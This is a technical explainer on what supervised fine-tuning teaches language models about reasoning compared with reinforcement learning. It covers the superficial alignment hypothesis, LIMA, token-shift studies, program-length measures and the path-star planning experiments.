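# What supervised fine-tuning teaches a language model about reasoning, and what it does not

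## How supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning train a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model on example answers to example prompts. In reinforcement learning (RL), usually a later stage, the model writes its own answers and a score determines which of them become more likely. Developers use both to turn a raw text predictor into a system that can work through a mathematics problem or write a program. According to a widely held view, SFT on worked solutions teaches a model only the format and style of reasoning, and new reasoning skill has to come from RL. Researchers disagree about this partly because they mean different things by a new skill.

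### Tokens, pretraining and the base model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. For any sequence, it computes the probability of each possible next token. To produce an answer, software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The same prompt can therefore yield many different answers, and each complete answer is called a rollout.

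Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. They repeatedly adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The result is a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then kept generating text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

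The base model already contained the fact. Cases like this make the superficial alignment hypothesis more plausible. This is the 2023 claim that a model's abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later training selects how those abilities are expressed. But recalling a president is easy, and the hypothesis may not hold for a twenty-step derivation.

### The loss in supervised fine-tuning

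For SFT, developers collect prompts and pair each prompt x with a reference answer y. When the aim is reasoning, y consists of a trace (the written-out working) followed by the final answer. A person may have written it, or a stronger model, in which case the training is a form of distillation. Training pushes down a number called the loss, which for one example is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

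Here θ is the model's parameters, yₜ is the t-th token of the reference, and π is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier reference tokens. Suppose the reference has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, they contribute 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30 to the loss, for a total of 3.10. The least likely token accounts for about three quarters of that total. Training changes θ to make the reference tokens more probable.

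In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. In use, the model has no reference text and has to continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes. This mismatch is known as exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the limits of plain SFT, together with overfitting and weak generalisation. A separate argument from 2024 is that teacher forcing can keep a model from learning to plan at all.

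SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. Lambert notes that in practice, however, developers leave the prompt tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions, and they change the parameters in smaller steps. For the open model OLMo 2, the peak step size (the learning rate) fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. A base model acquired all its abilities by predicting the next token of fixed text, so the form of the loss cannot by itself show that SFT teaches no skill. If SFT teaches none, the reason would have to be something about the data, the amount of it or how it is used.

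### Reinforcement learning with a checker

RL needs a score for each answer. A simple program can often supply one in mathematics and programming. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an openly published training recipe, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR, or here just RL). The recipe used about 30,000 prompts, each with an automatic check. For a school mathematics problem, the checker extracted the final number and compared it with the known result. For an instruction with a constraint, it tested whether the answer obeyed the constraint. DeepSeek used similar rules for the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), checking programs with a compiler and test cases and adding a reward for putting the trace inside designated tags. Neither set of checks tested whether the reasoning steps were sound.

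The quantity to maximise is the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from the training prompts and y from the model itself.

If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, J is the model's accuracy on the training prompts with one try at each. Developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

No reference solution appears in this objective, so the model has to find out from its own attempts what works. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used, samples a group of answers to the same question and compares them with one another. Each answer i gets an advantage

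Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two answers in a group of eight are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct answers and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages, while a clipping rule limits how far one update can go. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, because a correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer in the group. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved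 the problem.

When all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL of this kind can therefore work only on problems that the model already solves some of the time, and it needs many attempts. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model in *DeepSeek-R1* trained with RL directly from a base model, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

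### Whose answers the model trains on

The two methods update a model in similar ways. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares their gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a training step moves the parameters. SFT follows the gradient of log π(y | x) for an answer y from the dataset. RL follows the same gradient, multiplied by the reward, for an answer that the model has just written. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no further refinements, RL amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers generated as the model changes. GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely.

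So a good part of the difference between SFT and RL is where the answers come from. Data is on-policy if the model being trained generated the answers, and off-policy if they came from anyone or anything else. RL is designed to use on-policy data, but its data is only approximately on-policy because sampling is slow and developers use each batch for several updates. DeepSeek sampled 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 portions, one per update, so by the last portion the model had been updated fifteen times since it generated the answers. SFT usually uses off-policy data, but it can also use on-policy data. In rejection sampling, a developer samples many answers from a model, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes the same model on them.

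This makes SFT and RL hard to compare fairly. A typical experiment compares SFT on a stronger model's solutions with RL on the student's own attempts, so the loss, the source of the answers and the number of answers all differ. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) highlight the difference in number in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. SFT usually gets one correct answer per problem, while RL in their experiments generated eight attempts. To give SFT as many answers as RL, they had to enlarge its dataset from about 15,000 examples to about 138,000.

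### Three meanings of a new skill

The most common evidence that training has taught a skill is higher accuracy on a single try. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy, for example, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Single-try accuracy is what matters to users, but it can rise without the model learning to solve new problems. If a base model solves a problem once in fifty tries and training raises that rate to nine in ten, training has made the model reliable at something it could already do.

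A stricter standard asks whether the model now solves problems that were out of its reach before. The usual measure is pass@k: sample k answers to each problem and count the problem as solved if at least one is correct. If a single try succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, pass@1 is 0.02 and pass@128 is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 0.92. Pass@8 is only about 0.15, so a GRPO group of eight would contain no correct answer, and give no signal, about 85% of the time. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, pass@k is 0 for every k.

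In practice p has to be estimated, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that putting the estimate into the formula gives a biased result. They instead drew n answers, more than k, counted the c correct ones and computed 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that a random selection of k of the n answers includes at least one correct answer. With 4 correct answers in 200 and k = 100, it gives 0.94, compared with 0.87 from the simple formula.

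Codex, an early example, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred samples each. Further supervised fine-tuning on correct stand-alone functions raised these figures to 37.7% and 77.5%, although some of the gain may come from training examples that resembled the test problems in form.

Pass@k can overstate a model's reach, because in mathematics a model can get the right number by bad reasoning, and more tries mean more lucky hits. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by reading the traces for the hardest solvable problems in a school mathematics test. For 24 of the 25 that their base model had solved, at least one trace was valid. They also concede that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would contain a solution, so the measure is informative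 only at practical values of k, such as 128 or 1,024.

Another standard is transfer, which is whether the skill still works when the rules or subject change. Out-of-distribution tests measure transfer with tasks that deliberately differ from the training data. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses a card game in which the model must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt states the rule each time, so a model that has learned to do the arithmetic can adapt, but one that has learned that a king is 10 cannot. Other tests change the subject. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) takes models trained on mathematics and compares them on other kinds of reasoning and on tasks that involve no reasoning.

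Whether a method "teaches reasoning" can depend on which of these standards we apply, even for the same model. Yue and colleagues found that RL raised accuracy on a single try, but the base model solved more of the problems when both models had many tries.

### The view and its three claims

The view examined here starts from the claim, still current, that SFT on worked solutions teaches form and no new skill. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) credits SFT with teaching answer formatting and a step-by-step style, and warns of "superficial imitation or memorization". *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) uses the phrase "reasoning mimicry" for well-formed but shallow reasoning that fails to generalise. That paper fine-tuned small models, of one and three billion parameters, and *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* notes that imitation can go especially badly in small models.

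On this view, the problem comes from training the model to predict each next token of a fixed reference solution. *RASFT* (2026) objects that an expert's solution "provides only one possible solution path", whereas the model generates text according to its own probabilities. The SFT loss rewards the model for matching that path token by token, and training never tests whether a different path generated by the model would also work.

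Proponents of RL conclude from this that it should handle the rest of the training. DeepSeek took the idea furthest by training DeepSeek-R1-Zero without SFT, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model explores. The gain on AIME shows that RL can achieve a great deal without worked solutions, but not that SFT would have achieved less. DeepSeek put SFT back into the training of the final DeepSeek-R1 because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages.

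Fine-tuned models could be shallow even if the diagnosis is wrong. They may be shallow only because they saw a single answer to each problem, in which case training on more answers would be a remedy, as RL would. Hou and colleagues tested this by keeping the SFT loss and changing the data. When SFT had as many answers as RL, models fine-tuned only on mathematics did about as well on other kinds of reasoning as the model trained with RL.

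## The 2023 claim that fine-tuning only brings out what pretraining taught

The superficial alignment hypothesis dates from May 2023, when developers mostly used SFT to turn base models into chatbots. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier, and many groups were trying to match it by fine-tuning open models on ever larger collections of instructions and answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on only 1,000 examples, without RL.

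### LIMA and its thousand examples

The examples included 400 from the question-and-answer forums of Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit community for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200. The prompts ranged widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. The set contained about 750,000 tokens.

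The paper's hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, the later training that makes it useful as an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

Zhou and colleagues collected 300 new prompts and showed crowd workers two answers to each, one from LIMA, their fine-tuned LLaMA model, and one from another system. The workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding data of the same kind did not seem to help. When they fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack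 Exchange examples, ChatGPT's helpfulness scores for the model's answers stayed flat.

The paper's best argument for the hypothesis is about conversation. LIMA's training data contained no dialogues, yet the model could converse haltingly, and the researchers themselves rated 45.2% of its turns excellent. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised that to 76.1%. Thirty examples are too few to teach conversation from nothing, so the base model must have had most of the ability already.

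None of this measured reasoning. Most of the test prompts were requests for things like advice, explanations or stories, and the workers chose the answer they liked better. People have nevertheless drawn a general lesson about learning from the result. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, introduces LIMA by comparing it to a student who grasps the core ideas from a little good advice and can then solve unfamiliar exam problems, although LIMA was not tested on such problems.

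### Imitating ChatGPT

In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a study of weaker models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Several groups had already trained such models and announced that they were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of public ChatGPT output, including conversations that users had posted online.

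Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, however much imitation data they were trained on. Using larger base models did improve the scores.

The imitation models had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the LLaMA base model also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation model and 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. In one example, when asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

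However, SFT helped in the same paper when the training data matched the task. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 after training on the broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations. After training on 6,000 short questions and answers that resembled the test, it scored 27, not far below ChatGPT's 31.

It is hard to tell how much of that gain was knowledge, because the test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. This favors models that have learned to answer in two words over those that have learned to chat. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the falling scores to a conflict between the conversational training data and the tests. They concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little to a model's abilities, but left open whether a far larger and more varied dataset could do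 more.

### Which tokens change

Both experiments evaluated whole answers, whereas Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the effect of tuning token by token. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and answer so far, and recorded where the tuned model's token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

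For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, which Meta tuned with SFT and then with RL from human feedback, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, or 92.2% including the marginal ones. Two other pairs, in which the tuned model had received only SFT, had similarly few shifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", while words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly unshifted. The base and tuned models also agreed more as an answer went on.

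If tuning changes so little, a good prompt might replace it. Lin and colleagues tested this by putting the same prompt of about 1,000 tokens before every question. It contained a general description of a helpful assistant and three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the results on six qualities, from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for the version its developer had fine-tuned. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower than its chat version, 4.33 compared with 4.47. But Lin and colleagues wrote that tuning may still be necessary for reasoning in mathematics and programming, where the open models they tested remained weak.

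Their token test also has a limitation that matters more for reasoning than for chat. At every position, the base model sees what the tuned model has already written. If the tuned model has set up the right equation, the base model only has to continue from there, so a high rate of agreement does not show that it would have set up the equation itself. *Nudging* (2024) found the same broad agreement in other pairs of models, with more disagreement where the base model was uncertain, which is often where an answer could go several ways. If 7% of the tokens in a 300-token solution are shifted, 21 tokens differ, and changing just one token can turn a multiplication into a division.

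Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, ran a similar test on a model that writes long traces, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the traces of DeepSeek-R1. They compared it with much smaller Qwen models and counted every position where the two models' top choices differed. Against an ordinary chat model or a base model, the rate of disagreement fell to about 20% early in the answer, then climbed back to about 30% and stayed there. When they compared a chat model with its base model, the rate fell and stayed low.

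The difference in size does not seem to explain this, since a small model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on similar traces agreed closely with the large one throughout. The differing tokens were again mostly stylistic by Lin's standard, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", usually at the start of a sentence. In a trace, though, "alternatively" often marks a change of approach. Li and colleagues then had the large model write the openings of sentences and a weaker model complete them. The combination kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on four difficult tests, with 30% to 50% less computation. They concluded that reasoning ability is less superficial than the ability to follow instructions.

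The number of tokens that training shifts is a poor measure of what it has taught, as a result in *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows. Zhang, Liao and colleagues trained models on reasoning problems built from working programs, then applied Lin's test. SFT left 78.9% of positions unshifted and 5.5% shifted, much as chat tuning had in 2023. RL left 95.1% unshifted and 0.2% shifted. Yet RL often improved the models more, even though it would count as the more superficial method if few shifted tokens meant superficial training. It raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B from 64.2 to 69.0, while SFT raised it to 65.0.

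### Counting correct answers

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with known answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, starting at 100. For mathematics, they used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with 7,500 worked solutions for training.

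Accuracy kept rising with more data, roughly according to a power law. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, their fitted curve is

P ≈ 19.5 × D^(1/7.66)

where D is the number of training examples and P is the percentage of test problems solved. The curve gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.09. In programming the gain was much smaller, about 3% per doubling for the same model. The mathematics results showed a similar trend on a newer set of problems, which makes it less likely that the models had simply memorised the test.

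The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors had largely disappeared after 100 training examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept declining up to the full training set. On this evidence, the 2023 hypothesis explains the gains from the first 100 examples quite well, but it is a poor account of the gains from the several thousand after that.

They also repeated LIMA's method. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples of the test task, which was answering questions that require two facts in sequence. Then they counted each model's correct answers, and separately had GPT-4o choose between the two models' answers using LIMA's instructions for judges.

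| Training data | Correct, GSM8K | GPT-4o's preference, GSM8K | Correct, two-step questions | GPT-4o's preference, two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 LIMA examples | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| 1,000 task examples | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong about 85% of the time. GSM8K's solutions are terse, with a short question and a calculation on each line, while LIMA's are friendly and detailed. On the two-step questions, the judge's preference agreed with the models' accuracy, so such judges are not always misled, but there is no way to know when they are without an answer key.

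More judges would not solve the problem, since judges can agree because they are all swayed by confident, well-organised prose. In the LIMA study, crowd workers agreed with one another 82% of the time and with GPT-4 78% of the time, which Zhou and colleagues took as a sign that the ratings were reliable. But Gudibande and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of their imitation models followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, while the models' factual scores did not change. A preference score that stays flat as training data increases, as in LIMA, may only mean that the style is already good enough, so it cannot show that reasoning has stopped improving.

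That refutes the claim that a few examples are always enough, but not the claim that the ability comes from pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues measured accuracy on a single try, which could improve either because the model gained a new ability or because it used an old one more reliably.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing a reusable skill. They gathered 100 news events that postdate Llama 3's pretraining data and asked questions that needed one more step, such as who is the father of the artist with the most streamed song of 2023. Even with the relevant event in the prompt, the base model answered 34% correctly. Tuning on the LIMA examples raised this to 48%, so part of the difficulty was answering in a suitable form. A model fine-tuned on older two-step questions reached 71%. Those questions contained no information about the new events, so the extra gain had to come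 from better use of what was in the prompt. Some of it may still be a learned routine, because the training answers always recalled the relevant event before working out the answer.

### The hypothesis as a program length

Part of the disagreement was about definitions, because Zhou and colleagues had not defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" and their critics supplied their own. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed replacing these terms with a quantity researchers can estimate, the length of a computer program.

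A task T, in their definition, consists of a range of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are word problems and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is then

C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

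This program has to contain everything it needs. To solve 90% of school word problems, it would need some way of interpreting English, planning a solution and doing the arithmetic, and it would presumably be very long. The next definition gives the program free access to a model's parameters θ:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

With a good enough model, the program might only need to load the model, put a few words before the question and return the output. The difference C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many tasks of practical interest, C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small.

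Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task. But any program that reaches the target score gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote their programs in Python and did not count standard software libraries. They looked for short programs in three ways, each based on an older argument that fine-tuning is superficial:

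- **Prompts.** The program stores a compressed prompt, usually with some solved examples, and places it before each question. The model's parameters stay fixed.
- **Data.** The program stores a compressed set of training examples, fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, and then answers the questions.
- **Parameters.** The program stores a finished adapter, a relatively small set of additional parameters trained beforehand, and attaches it to the model. At the usual precision, each parameter takes 16 bits.

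The compression uses the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so predictable text takes fewer bits. The three reference tokens in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, would take about 0.15, 1 and 3.3 bits, or 4.5 in total. This is the SFT loss in different units. Training examples to which the model already gives high probability therefore add very little to the length of the program.

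Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, data at medium lengths and adapters at the longest. Without adaptation, the three base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Much of that length was the Python script itself. A program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, brought the same model to 78.4%. That program is about the size of one photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection, whereas the pretraining data ran to terabytes. Much longer programs barely improved the score.

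Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining, including SFT. They estimated the curves again for SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model. With the pretrained version, the best program reached 58.4% on GSM8K and was about 6.2 gigabytes long, roughly the size of the whole model. With the post-trained version, they reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. The pretrained version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 600 kilobytes to reach its best score of 67.6%.

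The researchers emphasise how much shorter the programs became. In their account, pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. But shorter programs do not account for the whole difference between the two versions of SmolLM3. The best score also rose by 24 points after post-training, and no program they found could reach that score from the pretrained model, even by replacing all its parameters. This does not show that SFT taught the model something new, because a better program may exist, post-training involves more than SFT, and the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training.

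### What a small number of bits leaves open

The 545-byte program is strong evidence for the 2023 hypothesis, at least on school mathematics. It is too short to hold much mathematics, so Olmo 3 32B must already have been able to solve most of these problems, and it must have scored low at first largely because it didn't answer in the expected way. If fine-tuning raised the model's score from below 30% to 72%, it would therefore be wrong to credit the rise to a new reasoning skill.

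The evidence is less clear for larger programs. Going from 72.2% to 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits as reaching 72.2%. A size of 151 kilobytes is small only compared with a pretraining corpus. As plain text, it would be about 25,000 words, far more than is needed to describe an answer format and enough for a good deal of mathematics instruction.

A short program can also contain a real skill. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers fits on one line. A model that learned it from fine-tuning would gain a procedure that works for any pair of numbers, and the program would hardly be longer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure how much information adaptation adds, but their measure does not distinguish information about format from information about method. They also decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial.

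The measure also leaves out the work of finding the program. For mathematics, 395,000 training examples were available, but the measure counts only what ended up in the finished program. An adapter might take a lot of training to produce and still be small. People who say that SFT cannot teach reasoning are usually thinking of the learning, not the size of the result.

Under this definition, the results of Raghavendra and colleagues no longer contradict the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues included the target score δ because some tasks may need a lot of information to reach the highest scores. A model can make most of its improvement with a few hundred bytes and keep improving with thousands of examples. But the hypothesis is now weaker than it was in 2023, because it is about how much fine-tuning needs to add rather than what fine-tuning teaches. Small sets of long reasoning traces,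 which researchers began to use in 2025, are consistent with the newer version whether they teach a method or only bring out one the model learned in pretraining.

### Which layers fine-tuning changes

Another approach is to look inside the network. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and the last layer's output determines the probabilities of the next token. If SFT only changed how a model expresses what it has already computed, adjusting the end of the stack might be enough. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme version of this idea in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They retrained only the final step, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, and found that this did not produce good results on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a model may hold knowledge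 in a form that such a simple adjustment cannot reach.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared every layer of the base and SFT versions of Mistral 7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At first sight, the measurements support the superficial view. In the largest model, the internal representations of the two versions were almost the same through the first 56 layers, with a similarity above 0.98 on a scale where 1 means an identical structure. Over the remaining layers, the similarity fell to about 0.94. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, the parameters of the last layers also changed the most.

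But the layers that change most were not the most useful to train. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five blocks of layers and attached adapters to selected blocks, keeping the total number of trainable parameters nearly constant. On GSM8K, OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% with adapters in a single inner block, compared with 28% when they were spread over all the layers. With the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last block gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all the layers. Training only the first block also did poorly in the larger models.

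This is hard to explain if SFT on mathematics changes only the final wording. Allowing the inner layers to change helped most, and those layers process the problem before the model produces its next token. But a format can also depend on the inner layers, since a model has to plan a step-by-step layout before writing it. The advantage was also smaller in other models, at about three percentage points for the 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

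Zhao and colleagues suggest that the middle layers combine new information with old, while the last layers overwrite what was there. To test this directly, they swapped blocks of layers between finished base and SFT models. In their example, from a general knowledge test, the swap changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. This effect is too small to show where a model stores what it learned, so the evidence for the middle layers comes mainly from the comparison of adapters.

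## The 2024 finding that next-token training can fail to teach planning

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) tested whether the training method itself makes some kinds of reasoning hard to learn, which comparing a model before and after fine-tuning cannot show. It introduced a small path-finding puzzle that people find easy. Models trained on it by ordinary next-token prediction did no better than guessing on new puzzles, even when they had fitted every training example.

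### Two older arguments

People who doubted that a next-token predictor could plan used to meet a standard defence from probability theory. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(y₁, …, y_L | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

This chain rule holds for every distribution over texts, including that of a perfect planner's answers. A model with exactly the right next-token probabilities would therefore produce the planner's answers, one token at a time. Trauger and Tewari (2025) prove in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* that if a model's next-token probabilities converge to the true ones, random sampling from the model reproduces the true distribution over whole sequences. They assume this convergence rather than prove it.

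Critics replied that real models make mistakes and that the mistakes compound. If each token is wrong with probability ε, the chance that an answer of L tokens contains no error is (1 − ε)ᴸ. At a 1% error rate, a 200-token answer has a chance of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of containing no error, so about 87% of such answers contain at least one.

The chain rule guarantees that a right predictor exists, but not that training finds it. The calculation about compounding errors assumes a model that is already right 99% of the time at each step, and describes what goes wrong when the model runs on its own output. Such a model would have learned to plan, and software that checked its steps and went back after a mistake might still get a good answer out of it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that on some tasks teacher forcing never produces an accurate predictor, which no checking afterwards can repair.

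### A graph with one decision

Their puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths leave one central node. Here is a small example with two paths and a start node S:

S → K → D → M

S → B → T → R

The prompt lists the edges in random order (T→R, S→K, D→M, S→B, K→D, B→T) and then names the start, S, and the goal, R. The correct answer is S, B, T, R. The edges at S don't show whether K or B leads to R, so a solver has to look ahead. The easy way is to work backwards from R. T leads to R, B leads to T, and S leads to B, so the first step must be to B.

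Teacher forcing splits this problem into separate predictions:

| Answer so far | Next node | How the model can find it |
|---|---|---|
| S | B | Trace the path back from the goal |
| S, B | T | Look up the edge that starts at B |
| S, B, T | R | Look up the edge that starts at T |

Only the choice of B needs planning. Every node after that has a single outgoing edge, so the model can find the next node by looking up the edge from the one the training text has just revealed. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. This lookup is easy to learn, and once the model can do it, the later tokens contribute almost nothing to the loss, leaving it little more to learn from them. If the model then guesses between K and B, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, all from one token.

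That token is hard to learn by itself. To arrive at B, the model has to perform a chain of internal steps, and if any step is wrong, the result is no better than a guess. A half-correct procedure does not lower the loss, so training cannot improve it gradually. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, a learner would have to search 100,000 combinations. The argument is partly intuitive, and Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that the search would be far smaller for a model already inclined to repeat one operation, which is all this puzzle requires.

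### What the models learned

They tested three models and trained two of them from scratch: GPT-Mini, a small Transformer (the network design behind most language models), and Mamba, which has a recurrent design. The third, GPT-2 Large, was a Transformer that OpenAI had pretrained on text. For each graph shape, the models trained on 200,000 examples with random node labels and were then tested on new graphs of the same shape.

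The researchers also tried two changes to the training. In reversed training, the model writes the path from the goal to the start, which makes every step a simple lookup. In teacherless training, a method that other researchers had proposed for faster text generation, dummy tokens replace the answer so far:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, ∗, …, ∗)

The model cannot look up a node it has not seen, so it has to work out every node from the graph alone. The table shows the percentage of new graphs for which each model got the whole path right. The number of nodes in each path includes the start node.

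| Training | Model | 2 paths of 5 nodes | 2 paths of 20 nodes | 5 paths of 5 nodes | 10 paths of 5 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-Mini | 49.8 | 49.1 | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| Standard | GPT-2 Large | 48.9 | 49.2 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| Standard | Mamba | 48.5 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 9.3 |
| Reversed | GPT-Mini | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Reversed | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| Reversed | Mamba | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
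| Teacherless | GPT-Mini | 99.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacherless | GPT-2 Large | 99.9 | 0 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| Teacherless | Mamba | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

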